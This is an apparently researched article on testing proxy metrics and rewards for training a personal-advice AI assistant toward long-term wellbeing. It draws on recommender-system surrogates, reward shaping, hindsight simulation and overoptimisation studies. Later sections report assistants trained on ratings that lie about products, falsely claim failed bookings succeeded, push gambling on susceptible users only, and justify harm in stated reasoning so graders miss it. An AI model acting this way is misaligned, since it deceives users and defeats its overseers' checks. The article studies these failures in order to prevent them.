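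The reported 95 per cent agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because the full data showed no statistically significant effect for about 79 per cent of versions. A rule that always predicted no significant effect would therefore have agreed about 79 per cent of the time. The early prediction found no significant effect for about 86.5 per cent of versions. Since these shares differ by 7.5 points, the conclusions could have agreed for at most about 92.5 per cent of versions, so the reported figure seems slightly too high.

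The results for launches are more informative. Of the versions that Netflix would have launched based on the early prediction, 79 per cent would also have passed on the full data, and these made up 65 per cent of all the versions that passed on the full data. For every 100 versions that passed, Netflix would have missed 35 and launched about 17 others whose benefit the full data didn't confirm. None of the versions it would have launched was significantly harmful. Zhang and colleagues at Netflix argue that the misses are acceptable because two-week tests allow a company to run up to four times as many experiments.

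Netflix later used past experiments to choose between two proxies, testing the new one on 123 experiments before adopting it, according to *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025). The team picked experiments similar to those it planned to judge with the proxy, which tested changes inside the product meant to increase engagement. Most of the experts at the workshop agreed that a surrogate works well only among experiments of the same kind, which supports this choice. For example, a surrogate that works for notifications may mislead a company about rankings.

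The same experts thought it rare for a change to help in the short run and hurt in the long run, or the reverse, but they listed changes in content quality as one exception. Facebook once gave some users a feed with weaker protection against clickbait and similar material. After a month they were seeing about 0.4 per cent more posts and other items, but after two years they were less active than other users. When YouTube ranked "trashy" and tabloid-style videos lower, watch time was down by 0.5 per cent after three weeks but was higher than a comparison group's after three months.

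Training an assistant to reassure people less and question them more is more like these changes than like moving a button, so the general rarity of reversals is only mildly comforting. The experts also acknowledge that there is little systematic public evidence on how effects change over time. Companies usually stop versions that look bad early, so they rarely learn how those versions would have done later.

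### Predicting return visits and listening

In *Surrogate for Long-Term User Experience in Recommender Systems* (2022), Wang, Sharma and colleagues at Google looked for a surrogate among things people do over a few weeks. They followed 2 million people who rarely visited a large recommendation platform. After five months, only about 2.3 per cent had become frequent visitors, so visiting frequency was a very sparse signal for judging any single recommendation. The researchers compared people who became frequent visitors with those who didn't on the variety of topics they looked at, how often they returned to the same topics and items, how much of each item they finished, and how soon they came back to particular pages.

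Among people who started out visiting equally often, some of these patterns predicted who would visit more often later. This comparison rules out starting frequency as the explanation, but curious people may both explore more topics and visit more often without the first causing the second. The researchers therefore added the patterns to a recommender's reward and tested the change in live experiments. They report that it improved long-term user experience. The experiments are better evidence than the correlations because they changed what the system did.

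Spotify used early listening to judge new podcasts before the long-term outcome was known. That outcome was the number of days a person listened to a podcast in roughly the two months after discovering it. *Impatient Bandits* (McDonald, Maystre and colleagues, 2023) compared ways of learning which of 200 new shows to recommend. The program was a *bandit*, an algorithm that repeatedly chooses among options while learning which gives the best results. It updated its estimate of each show every day as more listening data came in.

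A simpler version of the bandit looked only at whether people came back the day after discovering a show. It did about as well as the full version for the first month, but then settled on a small set of inferior shows and stopped improving. The full listening record was more useful, even when incomplete. With enough listeners, the first eight days explained half of the variation in the shows' average long-term results, and the first month explained 95 per cent. A version that waited 60 days for complete results had almost no information to guide its choices until then.

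*Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues, 2025) then reported a live test of the same prediction method, though without the bandit's deliberate exploration. The comparison system also aimed to increase listening over 60 days but could learn only from complete records of that period. With the new system, people listened to recently released shows on over 50 per cent more days per recommendation displayed. Across all shows in the tested part of the app, the increase was 7 per cent, but people discovered slightly fewer new shows per recommendation, so a company that judged the new system by discoveries alone would have rejected it.

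The bandit also relied on data from older podcasts. In simulations, when the researchers replaced what it had learned from them with neutral starting assumptions, it performed only about as well as the version that waited for complete results. Early listening was informative because new podcasts gained and lost listeners much as older ones had.

Google predicted return visits, Spotify predicted listening, and Netflix predicted a daily metric from its own service, so none of them predicted wellbeing. Netflix and Spotify also had an easier problem, because the two-month result they were predicting included the early days they measured. The experts at the workshop found that the short-run version of an outcome is often hard to beat as a surrogate for it. For the advice assistant, that would be the WHO-5 score at two weeks, not the thumbs-up. But relief from reassurance may not have worn off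 by then, so the company has to test this proxy too.

### A validation procedure for the advice assistant

The company could test its proxies as follows.

1. Before collecting any data, write down the proxies to test, the outcome and the pass mark. The candidates could be raters' preferences, the counsellors' rubric score, the question that users answer after two days, and the WHO-5 score at two weeks. The outcome is the WHO-5 score and the share of settled questions at twelve weeks.
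2. Build ten versions of the assistant that differ in ways that training might change it, such as clarity, warmth, length, candour and validation. Include at least two that the proxies might overrate.
3. Assign each user at random to one version, or to the current assistant, for the full twelve weeks. Switching versions between conversations would make it impossible to tell which one had affected the user.
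4. Measure how each version changes the proxies and the outcome compared with the current assistant, using different halves of the users for the two measurements.
5. Predict each version's effect on the outcome from the other nine versions, and check the prediction against the result.
6. Repeat the comparison in groups where the proxy might fail, such as users with symptoms of depression or users who ask the same question every few days.

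At 1,600 users per version, the study needs 17,600 people to answer at twelve weeks. This is expensive, but the company can test all its proxies on the same people. It could start with three or four versions, which would be too few to reliably estimate the relationship between a proxy and the outcome but might be enough to catch a bad proxy. Sigerson and colleagues report broad agreement that even a few long experiments are valuable for checking a surrogate.

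A reasonable pass mark is that the proxy predicts the direction of the effect for at least eight of the ten versions, and approves none that lowers the WHO-5 score by at least 2 points or breaks a limit on harm. If the comparisons were independent, random guessing would get eight or more right about one time in 18. The rule against harmful approvals should be stricter than the rule on missed improvements, because approving a bad version harms users, while missing a good one loses the company some time.

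The versions that a proxy might overrate are the most informative to test and the hardest to justify testing on people. If all ten versions are sensible, the company can't learn whether the proxy would approve a harmful one. The company should keep any extra validation of users mild, recruit volunteers who know that some versions may be less helpful, and give an independent group the power to stop a version early.

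A proxy can predict outcomes well on average but badly for some groups of users, so it matters to check groups separately. *PROXIMA* (2026), a method for auditing proxies that a company already uses, scores how reliable a proxy is and looks for the groups in which it fails. For example, ratings might predict outcomes well for people planning a fitness routine and badly for people seeking reassurance. The company could then keep ratings as the proxy for the first group and use a different one for the second.

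### Why a pass does not cover a new policy

Suppose the ten versions had differed only in clarity, and each unit of clarity had raised ratings by 0.5 and outcomes by 0.2. Ratings would have predicted outcomes perfectly, at 0.4 points of outcome per point of rating. The company then trains a new policy to earn high ratings, and the policy learns to add validation, which also raises ratings by 0.5 per unit. If it adds three units, ratings rise by 1.5, and the earlier study predicts that outcomes will improve by 0.6. Outcomes instead fall by 1.2, because each unit of validation lowers them by 0.4.

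The earlier study's finding was correct for the versions it tested. But high ratings usually followed clear advice then and often follow flattery now, so the assumption of comparability no longer holds. An expert at the workshop gave a similar example: in past experiments, engagement after 7 days had predicted engagement after 60 days. A team could raise the 7-day number by sending people a notification every 7 days, but it could then no longer use the old relationship to predict engagement at day 60. Training creates this problem more often than ordinary product changes do, because it searches for whatever raises the score.

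The company should rely on a proxy that passed an earlier test only for versions that behave like the ones tested. Before releasing a newly trained policy to everyone, it should give the policy to about 1,600 users for twelve weeks and keep the same number on the old one. Some of the second group should stay on the old policy until the six-month survey, in case the new one causes harm that appears slowly.

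## Turning late outcomes into a reward for each reply

A twelve-week trial produces one result for a whole policy, but training needs a score for every reply. To train for wellbeing, the company has to turn results that arrive months later into those scores. Anderson and colleagues describe three ways to do this, which differ greatly in cost.

| Method | Data the company needs | What training does | Main error |
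|---|---|---|---|
| Reply-level markers | A few hundred replies scored by experts, to check an automated grader | Makes replies with the marker more likely | The marker may not lead to better outcomes, or may do so only in some situations |
| Value model | Conversations with thousands of users whose outcomes are known | Makes a reply more likely if it raises the predicted outcome | The model learns which users do well, not which replies help |
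| Trajectory comparison | Pairs of whole trajectories with known outcomes | Makes every reply in the better trajectory more likely | Most of the difference between two people's outcomes has nothing to do with the assistant |

A value model also needs real outcomes, but once trained it can score new conversations immediately. Each new trajectory comparison means another twelve-week wait.

### Markers in a single reply

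The method that needs the fewest resources rewards features of a reply that psychologists have linked to wellbeing. Anderson and colleagues suggest checking whether a reply helps the user live with ambiguity instead of resolving it too early, whether it invites them to consider another perspective, and whether it keeps emotional support separate from endorsement. The "just busy" reply resolves the ambiguity with a guess and comforts the user by endorsing what they hope is true. The more candid reply acknowledges that the waiting hurts without agreeing that all is well.

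A language model can check for these markers just as it applies the counsellors' rubric, but the markers come from wellbeing research rather than clinicians' views of good care.

Anderson and colleagues cite a systematic review of flexible perspective-taking and emotional wellbeing, and a meta-analysis of how short-term changes in emotion relate to wellbeing, but both concern how people themselves think and feel. People who can live with uncertainty may well have better lives, but that doesn't show that an assistant improves someone's life by writing replies that accept uncertainty. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still have to validate the markers against outcomes that matter. The company could do this by adding the markers to the proxies in its ten-version study.

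Like the rubric, markers have the weakness of scoring one reply at a time. Telling a user that they don't have to decide anything today may help in the first week but prolong their indecision in the third month, yet it gets the full score for tolerating ambiguity both times.

### Predicting the outcome from an unfinished conversation

A *value model* predicts a user's later outcome from the conversation so far. It applies the idea of the surrogate index after every reply instead of once per experiment. To train one, the company takes conversations with users whose twelve-week outcomes it knows and fits the model to predict the outcome from the conversation up to and including each reply. At 200 replies per user, the 17,600 users in the ten-version study would supply about 3.5 million examples but only 17,600 outcomes.

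Suppose that before a reply, the value model predicts a 0.40 chance that the user will settle their question, and after the reply it predicts 0.46. The reply gets a reward of 0.06, and training makes similar replies more likely. If the model were accurate, this would largely solve the problem of dividing one late result among 200 replies. For example, the prediction would fall after reply 12, in which the assistant talked the user out of sending a direct question.

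But a value model can predict outcomes well for past users and still be a poor source of reward for training. Suppose that users who write calmly usually settle their questions because their problems are milder. The value model learns to treat calm messages as a good sign. The policy can then earn reward by calming people down with replies like "they're probably just busy," whether or not those replies help settle their questions.

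The company could reduce the confounding by occasionally choosing at random between two candidate replies and recording what happened to the users who received each. Any lasting difference between the groups would then come from the replies. But the effect of a single reply is usually too small to detect this way, as the earlier estimate of about 157,000 users per group suggests. The company would have to pool many replies of the same type, such as those that suggest asking the other person directly.

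### Rewarding progress without changing the goal

Rewards for progress can backfire even when progress is easy to measure. In a well-known experiment from the 1990s, researchers rewarded a program for moving toward a goal while it learned to ride a simulated bicycle. It learned to ride in a loop and collect the reward each time around. Similarly, if an advice assistant earned 0.06 whenever the prediction rose and lost nothing when it fell, it could collect rewards by repeatedly worrying the user and then reassuring them.

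Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out how to reward progress without creating such loops. Their method, *potential-based shaping*, gives every situation s a number Φ(s), called its potential. In the notation of the lecture notes *Inverse RL*, the extra reward for moving from situation s to situation s′ is:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

For the advice assistant, s is the conversation before a reply, s′ is the conversation after it, and the potential is the value model's prediction. The discount γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward's weight in training for each step of delay. With γ at 0.99 per reply, an outcome 200 replies later would count for 13 per cent of its value, so a company that cares about late outcomes should set γ to 1. F is then the change in the prediction, 0.46 − 0.40 = 0.06, and a fall in the prediction lowers the reward by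 as much as an equal rise increases it.

Ng and colleagues proved that adding F never changes which policy is best, however poor the potential is. They also proved that any other kind of added reward may make a worse policy look best, unless the developer can assume more about the task.

The guarantee holds only if the real outcome stays in the reward and the potential is zero when the trajectory ends. Both conditions are easy to overlook. The example below shortens a trajectory to four replies and counts a settled question as 1 and an unsettled one as 0.

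| Step | Prediction before | Prediction after | Reward if the question is settled | Reward if it isn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply 1 | 0.40 | 0.46 | +0.06 | +0.06 |
| Reply 2 | 0.46 | 0.44 | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| Reply 3 | 0.44 | 0.61 | +0.17 | +0.17 |
| Reply 4, then the real outcome | 0.61 | Set to 0 | 1 − 0.61 = +0.39 | 0 − 0.61 = −0.61 |
| Total | | | +0.60 | −0.40 |

The intermediate predictions cancel out, so the total reward is always the real outcome minus 0.40, the prediction before the first reply. The assistant can't affect that starting prediction. If its replies inflated the value model's prediction to 0.95 before a bad outcome, the reward for the last step would be −0.95 instead of −0.61, and the total would still be −0.40.

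Shaping can make a late reward less noisy, but it can't make the reward arrive sooner. Because the real outcome takes twelve weeks and many users never answer the survey, the company may be tempted to use the last prediction instead. The total would then be 0.61 − 0.40 = 0.21 whatever happened to the user, and it would rise to 0.55 if the replies led the value model to predict too high a value. Training would then reward the policy for raising the prediction, which makes the predictor another proxy.

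The guarantee also covers only the total, not the score of each reply. If the developer credits reply 1 with everything that follows it, the reply scores 0.60 or −0.40 depending on the outcome. The average of these scores over many users is correct, but the score for any one user is mostly noise. If the developer credits the reply only with its own 0.06, this noise disappears, but the score is the same whether or not the user's question was ever settled, and the policy learns any error in the value model. Developers can mix the two methods, but they need more users if they give more weight to outcomes and a better value model if they give more weight to predictions.

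Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* shows that, for several learning algorithms, shaping has the same effect as using the potential to set the learner's first estimates of how good its actions are. Language models are usually trained with different algorithms, but the comparison still helps explain what a bad potential does. The value model acts as a first guess, which real outcomes gradually correct. With outcomes from only a few thousand users, training may well stop before much of the error in that guess is corrected.

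Anderson and colleagues add that shaping helps with credit assignment but not with specifying the goal. If the company counts a hasty break-up as a settled question, shaping will only help the assistant learn faster how to cause hasty break-ups.

### Pinterest's downstream rewards

Pinterest uses learned predictions of later behaviour to choose which images people see. In the study of infrequent users mentioned earlier, Wang and colleagues trained a model to predict from a single day's activity which users would become regulars. About 4 per cent did. Given one person who became a regular and one who didn't, the model picked the right one 65 to 70 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The team used the model to decide which behaviours to reward.

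One of the rewards adds up the saves, downloads and screenshots that follow a recommendation in the same session, with less credit for later ones. Pinterest's ranking model learns to predict this reward for each image and combines that prediction with predictions of immediate actions. In a live test, the number of sessions with at least one meaningful action rose by 0.36 per cent, and weekly active users by 0.1 per cent. The reward doesn't include whether the person came back, so the guarantee of potential-based shaping doesn't apply, and only the live tests connect the reward to retention.

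Those tests caught a mistake in another reward, which penalises images that people open and then close almost immediately. The team first set the limit at one second for everyone. Overall results on the home page improved, but over a longer period, retention and engagement trended downward among non-core users. For them, opening an image for even half a second often led to further activity. When the team lowered the limit for these users to half a second, the trends turned positive for both core and non-core users.

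An advice assistant could run into the same problem. One user may write "ok, thanks" because they know what to do next, and another because they have given up on getting a useful answer. Pinterest could find its mistake because it can see within weeks whether each person returns. The assistant's developer would have to find its mistakes using survey answers from a minority of users.

### Comparing whole trajectories

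Anderson and colleagues' most expensive option is to compare whole trajectories by how they turned out, for example by preferring those that end in less regret. The company pairs two users who arrived with similar problems, checks which was doing better after twelve weeks, and labels that user's trajectory as preferred. Direct preference optimisation then raises the probability of every assistant reply in the preferred trajectory relative to those in the other. The company doesn't have to work out which replies helped, because harmful replies should appear more often in the worse trajectories and so become less likely over many pairs.

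The problem is the number of pairs needed. In the first example of a wellbeing survey, the better version of the assistant raised scores by only a tenth of a standard deviation. If one user of each version were chosen at random, the user of the better version would have the higher score only 52.8 per cent of the time, so the label would favour the worse version in 47.2 per cent of pairs. The company would need about 2,500 pairs for an 80 per cent chance of finding out which version is better. It would need only about 35 if the labels were as consistent as the raters who preferred reply A 73 per cent of the time. These figures are for a single choice between two versions, and training involves thousands of choices.

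A more specific outcome, such as whether users settle their question, makes the labels less noisy. Suppose 40 per cent of users settle it with the better version and 30 per cent with the worse one. Then in 46 per cent of pairs, only one user settles the question, and in 61 per cent of those pairs the better version gets the preferred label. Matching users on how they were doing at the start would remove more of the noise.

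Ideally, the company would see how the same person fared after each of two replies, which is impossible with a real person but easy with a simulated one.

### Simulating the next few turns

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, score a reply by simulating what comes after it. A language model plays the user for a few more turns, and the reply's reward is the average score of the conversations that result:

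score of a conversation = task success − length penalty + interactivity

Task success compares the final document, program or answer with a reference solution. The length penalty grows with the amount of text the user has to read and write, up to 1. Another language model rates interactivity from 0 to 1.

In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for a program that splits a text file into words. The original model wrote the program immediately and wrongly assumed that the user wanted punctuation and common words removed. The trained model asked questions first. A judge that rated the helpfulness of the reply alone preferred the immediate program. Simulating two or three more turns reversed the preference, because the simulated user's answers led to a correct program. The franker reply to the user with the unanswered messages might also be rated higher after simulated turns, since it too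 asks a question before offering an answer.

The training helped, though the models remained weak at the tasks. On hard maths problems, the trained model reached 16.5 per cent accuracy, compared with 12.5 per cent for a model that had only been instructed to ask questions. Wu and colleagues also had 201 people each write a document with one of three assistants. They report that, compared with the original model, the trained model increased satisfaction by 17.6 per cent and reduced the time people spent by 10.4 per cent. One participant complained that the original model "just agreed with me on pretty much everything".

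On a separate test, the trained model asked for clarification on 53 per cent of ambiguous questions, up from 16 per cent. But it also asked more questions when it didn't need to, and answered only 72 per cent of clear questions directly, down from 90 per cent.

This reward depends partly on whether the task succeeded, unlike the simulated emotion scores used by Tencent's researchers. But judging success requires a reference solution, and a question like whether to keep waiting for somebody doesn't have one. Wu and colleagues recommend looking two turns ahead, which works for a document but would miss almost everything that happens to the advice assistant's user.

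The quality of the simulated user matters too. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of the same 3-billion-parameter assistant against different user simulators. One simulator was a language model instructed to play a user, and another was the same model trained further on messages that real people had sent to chatbots. At the end of each simulated conversation, two judge models that knew the user's goal scored the assistant.

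| How the team tested the assistant | Before training | Trained with the role-playing simulator | Trained with the simulator based on real messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges' score with the role-playing simulator, out of 100 | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| Judges' score with the simulator based on real messages, out of 100 | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |
| Share of choices in which people preferred it to the untrained assistant | – | 50.6% | 58.1% |

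The assistant trained with the role-playing simulator gained 20 points in conversations with that simulator, but 283 people doing writing tasks didn't detectably prefer it to the untrained assistant. Using a larger model for the role play produced no significant gain. Role-playing models tend to be more cooperative and better organised than real users, who may withhold information or write ambiguously. On a separate benchmark, the choice of simulator made the biggest difference in open-ended tasks such as creative writing, and no significant difference in maths or programming. Personal advice is closer to the open-ended tasks.

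These results seem to conflict with those of Wu and colleagues, who used a role-playing simulator and still found improvements with real people. The studies differ in several ways, including the base model and the participants' ratings, but the reference solutions may explain part of the difference in results. Tying the reward to a correct final result limits how much an assistant can gain by exploiting a simulator's habits. A personal-advice simulator would have no correct result to tie the reward to, which is a good reason to base it on real users' messages. In both studies, people judged the assistant during or just after using it, so neither study measured later effects.

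### Letting raters see what happened next

The simulator can also generate what happens after the conversation, so that the rater judges the advice by its results. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) call this *hindsight simulation* in *RLHS*. They argue that ordinary preference training goes wrong because raters have to predict whether advice will turn out well, and the assistant can influence that prediction.

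They describe the user's utility as the sum of the benefits from what the user does after the conversation. The rater's *foresight value* averages this utility over the situations that the rater thinks likely:

foresight value = expected utility, given what the rater believes after the conversation

An assistant can raise this number by giving better advice or by making the rater too optimistic. The *hindsight value* uses a different source of beliefs:

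hindsight value = expected utility, given what a separate world model predicts

The *world model* is a language model that simulates what happens next. If the developer leaves the conversation out of its instructions, the assistant's replies can't change how the model simulates the world and can affect the result only through what the user decides to do. Liang and colleagues therefore argue that even an inaccurate world model gives the assistant no reason to mislead people.

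They tested the method on simulated advice about shopping, restaurants and online courses. In each setting, the assistant could see a table with the price and eight features of three options, and the user could see few or none of these details. The user had one firm requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. Training proceeded in four steps:

1. A language model playing the user asked the assistant about the options.
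2. It chose one of them or bought nothing.
3. With hindsight training, it then learned whether its choice met the requirement. With ordinary training, it skipped this step.
4. It compared the service with that of another simulated assistant, and the preferred conversation became a training label.

The researchers could also use the table of options to measure exactly how well each user did. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying something that failed the requirement scored −1. A suitable purchase scored the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid. In one example, two televisions met the 8K requirement. Buying the $1,438 television scored 1, and buying the $1,860 one scored 0.77.

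With ordinary training, the assistant learned to please people and mislead them. In the television example, it claimed that a third television was the cheapest one with 8K, though the table didn't specify that model's resolution, and the simulated customer bought it. In one set of runs, average satisfaction reached 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while true utility fell to −0.71. With hindsight training, satisfaction was 0.41 and true utility was 0.18. Ordinary training also raised satisfaction and lowered utility in the restaurant and course settings, while hindsight training substantially improved utility.

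Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people for a study of shopping only. Each person had one shopping task, chose from set questions to ask about the products, and decided whether to buy. They rated the assistant from 1 to 5, learned whether any purchase met the requirement, and rated the assistant again. Buyers could then keep or return the item.

| Average result | Ordinary training | Hindsight training |
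|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

Ratings collected at the end of the conversation would have been almost the same for the assistants, and slightly higher for the one that people much more often regretted using. This is direct evidence from real people that immediate approval can hide a large difference in results.

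### From a product table to a person's life

The shopping study was an unusually good case for hindsight because the answer already existed during the conversation. The world model only had to reveal whether the television had 8K resolution. A rater who had read the product table at the time could have caught the same false claims without any simulation, so part of the benefit may come from giving raters the facts rather than from letting them look back. When the advice assistant's user asks why somebody hasn't written, there is no such table, so the world model has to invent the next three months, including how the other person behaves.

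Keeping the assistant's influence out of the simulation is also much harder for personal advice than for shopping. A shopping simulation needs only the product table, the requirement and the purchase, but almost everything the company knows about a user seeking personal advice comes from their conversations with the assistant. If the assistant has spent weeks explaining that slow replies are normal, the user will start to describe the relationship that way, and a world model given those messages will probably predict a better outcome. The company could give the model only the user's first messages, but those would leave out everything that has happened since.

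Errors in a world model can distort the assistant's advice even when the assistant can't influence the model. Suppose that asking the other person directly leaves half of users better off, but the world model predicts that it will help 80 per cent of them. The assistant gains nothing by lying, but training will still push it to recommend asking directly too often.

Users judging advice in hindsight may also not know about the option they didn't take. Liang and colleagues describe a customer who wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. The assistant recommended a $950 model as the only suitable one, although another suitable model cost $770. The customer got adjustable racks and never learned about the cheaper machine. Similarly, a user who waits three months and then meets somebody else may be satisfied with the advice, without knowing that one direct question could have spared them most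 of the wait.

Nor is it obvious how far ahead the simulation should look. Liang and colleagues prove that, after N steps of hindsight, the error in comparing two policies is at most:

γ^(N+1) × (largest benefit per step − smallest benefit per step) / (1 − γ)

If each step is a week and people value each week 10 per cent less than the one before, twelve weeks of hindsight can miss up to 25 per cent of the largest possible difference. With a weekly drop of only 1 per cent, it can miss up to 88 per cent. These are worst cases, but for decisions that affect years of someone's life, a good result at twelve weeks may be weak evidence of a good long-run outcome. Liang and colleagues write that a simple simulation may not be enough for complex, multi-stage situations.

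When they replaced the 70-billion-parameter world model with the assistant's own 7-billion-parameter model, which simulated outcomes less accurately, true utility fell only from 0.18 to 0.12. A rough simulation may be enough to remove the worst incentives. Some benefits also carried over to other tasks. After hindsight training on shopping alone, an assistant's average accuracy on tests for made-up information rose from 0.44 to 0.50, while ordinary training lowered it to 0.43. But a measure of how far its answers shifted with the user's stated preferences, which is closer to sycophancy, improved only from 0.685 to 0.667.

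The company can test a world model before training on it. It could give the model each user's first conversation from the ten-version study, have it simulate the next twelve weeks, and compare the results with what those users reported. If 30 per cent of real users settled their questions but 70 per cent of simulated ones did, the model overestimates good outcomes. That matters less if it overestimates them equally for every version, because preference labels depend only on differences. A world model is unfit for training if it ranks the most reassuring version above the most candid one when real users did better with the candid one.

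If the world model passes, raters should see several possible futures for each reply, with each outcome appearing as often as it did for real users. The other person should write back in some futures and stay silent in others. If raters saw only one future per reply, their rating of the advice would depend partly on which future they happened to see.

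## Limiting what optimisation does to a proxy

A proxy that passes the ten-version study, such as the counsellors' rubric or a hindsight rating, can still fail once the company trains a policy on it, because training reinforces whatever raises the score. Past some point, the score keeps rising while users stop benefiting or become worse off. Researchers call this *overoptimisation*.

### Four ways a tested proxy can fail

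Goodhart's law covers several failures that need different remedies. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses four categories that David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant proposed in 2018.

Every score contains some error, so the reply with the highest score usually owes part of its lead to luck. If quality and error are independent and normally distributed, then on average:

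lead in quality = lead in score × variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error)

If reply quality and scoring error have equal variances, a reply that scores 2 points above average is expected to be only 1 point better than average. Manheim and Garrabrant call this *regressional Goodhart*. It makes the company overestimate its progress, but under these assumptions it never makes users worse off, because higher-scoring replies are still better on average.

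*Extremal* failure comes from replies unlike any in the tests. Suppose the ten versions ranged from curt to friendly, and warmer replies were associated with better outcomes. A reward model fitted to those versions may keep rewarding extra warmth far beyond friendliness, until the assistant tells users it loves them. Gao and colleagues give the similar example of length, which can indicate quality in the training data but stop doing so when replies get very long. They think extremal failure explains most of the decline in true reward in their experiments.

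In *causal* failure, the proxy and the outcome are correlated, but neither causes the other. For example, the value model predicted better outcomes from calm messages because users with milder problems tend to write them. In the worst case, this leads to the surrogate paradox, where an intervention improves the proxy but makes the outcome worse.

The last category, *adversarial* failure, covers policies that manipulate the measurement. An assistant rewarded on follow-up surveys could raise its average score by telling struggling users that the survey isn't worth their time. Gao and colleagues thought the models in their 2022 study were too weak to do this and warned that their results might not hold for models that could.

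### When the policy changes the person who rates it

An assistant can also raise its score by changing what the user wants or expects, which is one cause of response shift. Suppose a user rates their relationship 3 out of 10 in March. A candid assistant helps them find a new relationship, which they rate 6 in June. A reassuring assistant instead lowers their standards until they rate the same relationship 7. A company that trains on June ratings will favour the reassuring assistant, and a longer follow-up won't correct the mistake, because the lower standards also affect later ratings.

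*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) extends the usual mathematics of reinforcement learning to let a person's reward function change over time, partly in response to the AI system. It shows that ordinary reward modelling, and reinforcement learning in recommender systems, most closely resemble objectives that reward a system for influencing people's preferences or locking them in.

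The company could score a user's relationship in June by the standards the user held in March, which would remove the reward for lowering those standards. But if the user believed in March that jealousy was a sign of love and has since learned better, this scoring would penalise the assistant for helping. Somebody has to decide which changes of mind count as improvements. The paper compares eight possible definitions of alignment for people whose preferences change. It would help to ask users in advance which of their standards they are willing to let the advice assistant challenge.

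### The overoptimisation curve

Measuring overoptimisation with human raters would take very many ratings, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model instead. This "gold" model, with 6 billion parameters, defined the true reward and labelled 100,000 pairs of replies. The researchers trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on most of these labels, optimised GPT-3 policies against the proxies, and scored the optimised policies with the gold model.

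One of their two methods was *best-of-n sampling*, in which the policy writes n replies and the proxy picks the best, as Chai's app did with four. They measured how far this moves the policy from its starting point with the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*. For each reply that the new policy writes, this takes the logarithm of how many times more likely the new policy is to write it than the old one, and then averages the results. The distance d is the square root of the divergence. For best-of-n sampling:

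d = √(log n − (n − 1)/n)

true reward = d(a − b·d)

Here a sets how fast the true reward rises at first, and b sets how fast the proxy's errors offset that rise. The table shows an illustrative case with a = 1, b = 0.4 and the starting policy's reward set to 0.

| Replies to choose from (n) | Distance d | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 0.48 |
| 12 | 1.25 | 0.62 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 0.46 |
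| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.07 |

The proxy score rises at every step, but the true reward peaks near n = 12. Choosing from 3 replies benefits users about as much as choosing from 100, and choosing from more than about 1,400 would be worse than picking a reply at random. Gao and colleagues proposed the formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted their results up to n = 60,000.

With reinforcement learning, the true reward followed d(a − b·log d), which also rises and then falls. Reinforcement learning moved the policy much further for the same gain, so a safe distance for one method may not be safe for the other. Larger proxy models and more labels reduced the damage, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance.

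Later researchers found that removing the reward model doesn't remove the problem. In 2024, Rafailov and colleagues reported the same rise and fall for methods such as direct preference optimisation. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, worked out how the number of labels matters, which the 2022 study had not pinned down. In their simplified model, the gain in true reward can't exceed:

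σ√(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

K is the KL divergence the developer allows, M is the number of comparisons, p is the share of possible replies that are relevant to a given prompt, and σ is the standard deviation of the true reward across replies. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit, so allowing more divergence than the labels support gains nothing and risks overoptimisation. Raising pM from 1,000 to 100,000 lifts the ceiling set by the labels only from 3.9σ to 4.9σ.

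Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted pattern with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of up to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. The formula explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in their results. A company with ten times as many labels can therefore allow only about 2.3 more units of divergence.

In both studies, the labels came from the same gold model that defined the true reward, so the results don't cover the gap between raters' choices and wellbeing. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their setup leaves out any mismatch between labels and what people intend.

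### Training on feedback from susceptible users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model with safety training, on ratings from users simulated by a language model. The conversations covered therapy-like support, bookings, advice about risky choices, and politics, and the simulated users rated each reply from 1 to 10. In each round, the researchers treated the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, and trained the model on both. They repeated this with the updated model until ratings stopped rising.

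When every simulated user rewarded harmful replies, the policy learned to produce them within a few rounds. In the therapy-like conversations, it encouraged habits that users had asked for help with, such as gambling. In the booking conversations, where the tool always failed, it learned to claim that the booking had gone through. Larger models from another family, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful.

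The researchers then made only 2 per cent of the therapy users susceptible. Background information described these users as gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. The trained policy encouraged harmful habits among the susceptible users and gave everyone else appropriate advice. Williams and colleagues report that this also happened when the background didn't describe the susceptible users as gullible, so the policy could apparently use other cues to tell the groups apart.

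Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between this policy and the original model. The researchers also had a similar policy, trained with 10 per cent susceptible users, write out its reasoning before replying. It nearly always justified harmful replies by appealing to the user's wellbeing, so a grader that relied on the stated reasons would have missed the problem.

Adding ordinary safety data to the training also didn't help much, even when it made up 75 per cent of the total. It improved the models' scores on the standard tests but didn't make the therapy conversations less harmful.

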